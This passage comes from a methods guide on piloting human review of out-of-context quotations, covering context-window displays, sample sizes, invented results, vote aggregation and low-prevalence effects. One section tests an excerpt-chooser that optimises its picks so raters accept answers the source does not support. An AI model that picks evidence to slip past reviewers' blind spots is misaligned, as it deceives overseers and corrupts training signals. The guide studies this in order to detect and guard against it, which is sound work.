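The simplest method is to leave the source unchanged and choose a misleading excerpt. The team can start a quotation just after a hedge in the source, or quote a figure that the source later corrects. To also control the distance between the excerpt and its qualification, an editor can make copies of the source with the qualification in different places. One copy of the Harbour Road report could have the correction straight after the collision figure, another at the end of the paragraph, and a third in the next paragraph. Each rater would see only one copy.

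Kamoi and colleagues cite evidence that when people write contradictory examples to order, single words or sentence patterns can reveal the label. Raters could learn these clues too, so any feature of the bad examples has to be just as common in the sound ones. If some bad excerpts start in the middle of a sentence, a similar share of sound ones should too. If an edited source describes one figure as "provisional", some sound quotations should come from sources that use the word about a different figure.

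The trimmed excerpt about the dimmer light can go in both groups, as a bad example when cited for "The new lamps slowed traffic" and a sound one when cited for "The new lamps may have slowed traffic". The test then also needs some wrong answers that contain "may", or raters will learn to trust the word.

To check for remaining clues, the team can show a few people only the answers and their excerpts, using a set in which half the pairs are sound. If people can tell the sound pairs from the unsound ones much more than half the time, something other than the missing context reveals the label.

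### Running the four displays

Suppose the team has 400 sound quotations and 100 out-of-context ones. Of the 100, 40 are missing a negation, 30 a hedge and 30 an attribution. The missing words are elsewhere in the quoted sentence in 25 cases, elsewhere in the paragraph in 35, elsewhere in the section in 20, and further away in 20.

The team assigns 120 raters at random to four displays, 30 to each. Three displays show a fixed window of a sentence, a paragraph or a section. The fourth starts with the sentence and adds the paragraph on the first click and the section on the second. Each rater judges 50 quotations, 10 of them taken out of context, and three raters judge each quotation in each display. Each display has the time limit planned for it in real use.

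The software records each verdict, the time it took and any request for more text. It should also ask raters to click the sentence that decided their verdict, because a rater can reject a bad quotation without noticing the missing words. It should ask this after approvals as well as rejections, so that rejecting doesn't take more work than approving. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) hypothesizes that people correct fewer of an AI's suggestions when correcting takes extra work. It also predicts that the first three items in a set of ten shape how much people trust the rest, which is a reason to shuffle the order for each rater.

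A team can use a few easy items to check whether raters are paying attention. In their 90-second experiment, Parrish and colleagues made about 10% of the tasks catch trials. When workers had snippets, a catch trial paired the wrong answer with text from an unrelated question, so anyone making an effort could reject it. Workers who scored below 60% after at least five catch trials could not continue, and only 6.2% were removed this way. A team can make similar catch trials with excerpts from unrelated sources. It should not remove raters for missing out-of-context quotations, because that would inflate the noticing rate it is trying to measure.

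### How many judgments the pilot needs

Suppose raters notice 60% of the qualifications in one display and 75% in another. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power), and a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. With p₁ = 0.60, p₂ = 0.75 and their average p = 0.675, the number of judgments needed per display is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

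This gives (1.30 + 0.55)² / 0.0225, or about 150 judgments. Only judgments where the window includes the missing words count towards this number. In the set above, the paragraph includes the missing words for 60 quotations, which gives 180 judgments in the paragraph display.

The formula assumes independent judgments, but a careless rater is likely to be careless on several items. Parrish and colleagues found large differences between workers, and those who did well in one condition tended to do well in the others. The team therefore multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of relevant judgments per rater and ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same rater. If ρ is 0.05, six relevant judgments per rater raise the requirement to about 190, so 180 is slightly too few, and twenty raise it to nearly 300. Hiring more raters for fewer judgments each is therefore more efficient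 than giving the same raters more work.

Smaller differences take far more data to detect. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% takes about 1,470 judgments per display. The team should also choose its main comparison in advance, because four displays make six pairs. Testing all six at an overall 5% level raises the basic requirement from 150 judgments per display to about 235.

### Reading a decision from the results

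All the results in this table are invented.

| | Sentence | Paragraph | Section | Expand on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-context quotations accepted (false positive rate) | 75% | 52% | 52% | 69% |
| Sound quotations rejected | 4% | 5% | 9% | 4% |
| Caught when the missing words are in the same paragraph | 39% | 77% | 65% | 47% |
| Missing negations caught | 25% | 65% | 55% | 35% |
| Missing hedges caught | 43% | 53% | 40% | 47% |
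| Missing attributions caught | 7% | 20% | 47% | 10% |
| Median seconds per judgment | 52 | 76 | 170 | 61 |
| Judgments with a request for more text | – | – | – | 22% |

The paragraph and section displays have the same false positive rate, but the section takes raters more than twice as long and leads them to reject more sound quotations. The third row helps explain why the section does no better. Both displays show the whole paragraph, but raters who saw the section caught fewer of the losses within that paragraph, a gap of 12 points (95% interval about 1 to 22, allowing for repeated judgments by the same raters). Raters also catch the most errors per hour with the paragraph display, by the formula used earlier.

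Letting raters expand the context on request didn't help much. If, for example, they asked for more text on 24% of the out-of-context quotations and 21% of the sound ones, their requests would have had little to do with whether a quotation was out of context.

On these results, the team should choose the paragraph unless attributions matter a lot. The false positive rates were equal overall, but raters caught 47% of missing attributions with the section and only 20% with the paragraph. A team whose sources often report other people's claims could also test, on attributions alone, the display suggested earlier that adds the speaker's introduction to the paragraph. The averages depend on the mix of losses in the pilot, so the team should reweight them to match the mix it found when measuring F(w).

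If several raters will judge each answer in real use, the way their votes are combined also affects the results. If the raters judge independently and all losses of one kind are equally hard to spot, a majority vote of three with the paragraph display would raise the share of negations caught from 65% to 72%, but lower the share of attributions caught from 20% to 10%. A majority vote does worse than a single rater whenever each rater is more likely to be wrong than right. Rejecting a quotation when at least one of the three raters rejects it would catch 49% of the attributions, but would also reject 14% of the sound quotations.

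Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, observed this with images of blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51% of them, and majority votes of seven students missed even more.

### Letting the excerpt chooser pick again

The first round measures how well raters catch the quotations the team collected. If the raters' verdicts will also train the system or choose between its drafts, the team needs a second round in which it gives the excerpt chooser the window size and lets it adapt its choices.

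For each answer in the set, the team gives the system the source and the window width, and asks for the excerpt that raters are most likely to accept. The system could propose ten excerpts and submit the one the reward model scores highest. The answers stay the same, including those the source doesn't support. New raters then judge the new excerpts. They also judge some excerpts from the first round, so the team can check whether they are more lenient than the first group.

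Suppose the false positive rate rises from 52% to 74% with the paragraph and from 52% to 61% with the section (these figures are invented too). The final rate is now 13 points lower with the section, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 22. A team that uses ratings only to measure a system could still prefer the paragraph, but a team that trains on them would have good reason to accept the extra expense of the section, or to keep the paragraph and add an opponent.

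The team should also mark where the missing words are in the new excerpts. If they are further from the quotes than before, the chooser is picking quotes whose missing words fall outside the window, as in the earlier model of selection. If they are no further away but raters miss more of them, the chooser is picking quotes whose qualifications raters overlook. The second round may still understate the problem, because a system trained on thousands of verdicts could choose better than one given only an instruction.

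### How a pilot can mislead

In this pilot, 20% of the quotations are out of context. If each rater also gets five attention checks, 27% of the items are bad. The real rate may be 5% or much less. Research on visual search suggests that this difference matters, because people miss a target, such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag, more often when it is rare. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most 10% of images.

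Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that making targets rare leads people to demand more evidence before reporting one, but does not reliably change how well they can tell targets from other items. The average increase in the evidence people demanded was large, but it may be overstated because smaller studies tended to report bigger increases.

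If raters of quotations behave the same way, a pilot with many bad quotations will make them more suspicious than they would be in regular work, so they will catch more errors but also reject more sound quotations. Suspicion can also make people ignore evidence altogether. Parrish and colleagues showed workers arguments, half of which defended a wrong answer, and 21 of the 91 workers in a follow-up survey said they chose to ignore the arguments.

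This is why the pilot has to include sound quotations. Suppose a new display raises the share of bad quotations that raters catch from 60% to 75%, but also raises the share of sound ones they reject from 4% to 10%. The usual measure of how well people tell two groups apart, d′, is about 2.0 with both displays, so the raters have become more willing to reject quotations without getting better at judging them.

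Running the whole pilot at a realistic rate of out-of-context quotations would take a lot of rater time. At 2%, raters would have to make 7,500 judgments per display to include 150 judgments of out-of-context quotations. Testing only the winning display at 5% instead would take 3,000 judgments, or about 63 hours if that display shows the paragraph.

Feedback changes raters' behaviour too. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people were told after each item whether they were right. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people moved the other way and counted more items as the rare kind. The pilot should therefore give feedback only if raters will get it in real use.

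The mix of check items also has to match real use. In a field experiment with 290 people, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells at 20% in the unlabelled images but varied it in the check images, where people got feedback. When 20% of the check images were cancerous, people missed 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images. When half were cancerous, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

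Check items may help only with the kinds of error they contain. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had people search for two rare letters and added trials that always contained one of them. When all the added trials contained the same letter, people found that letter more often but got no better at finding the other. If every check item is missing a "not", raters may get better at spotting negations but not attributions.

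In the 90-second experiment, workers' accuracy rose by about four points between their first ten tasks and their last ten. Raters may need longer to learn to use a section than a sentence, which could favour the sentence in early judgments, so the team should compare the displays again using only the later ones. A short pilot can also miss the effects of boredom. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention, so some pilot sessions should last as long as a normal working session.

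The answer key can be biased against wide windows. If the people who made it read only the paragraph, they will have marked some out-of-context quotations as sound, and raters who find the problem elsewhere in the section will be scored as wrong. Suppose 5% of the quotations marked "sound" are actually out of context, and raters with the section display catch 40% of them. Those catches alone add about two percentage points to the share of "sound" quotations rejected, which is half the gap between the paragraph and section displays in the table. Someone should reread the whole source for every "sound" quotation that two or more raters rejected.

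Removing disputed quotations makes the key more reliable but the task easier. Kamoi and colleagues dropped 12.5% of the claims in one part of their data because annotators disagreed about them. In a rating pilot, many disputed cases would probably involve a missing hedge, since careful readers differ on how much it matters. The team should keep those cases and report them separately.

After adopting a window, the team can keep adding a few quotations it knows are out of context to raters' normal work. Airports in many countries do something similar. Becker and colleagues describe software that inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells screeners when they have found one. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain. If raters start catching fewer of the added quotations, they may have stopped reading the context.
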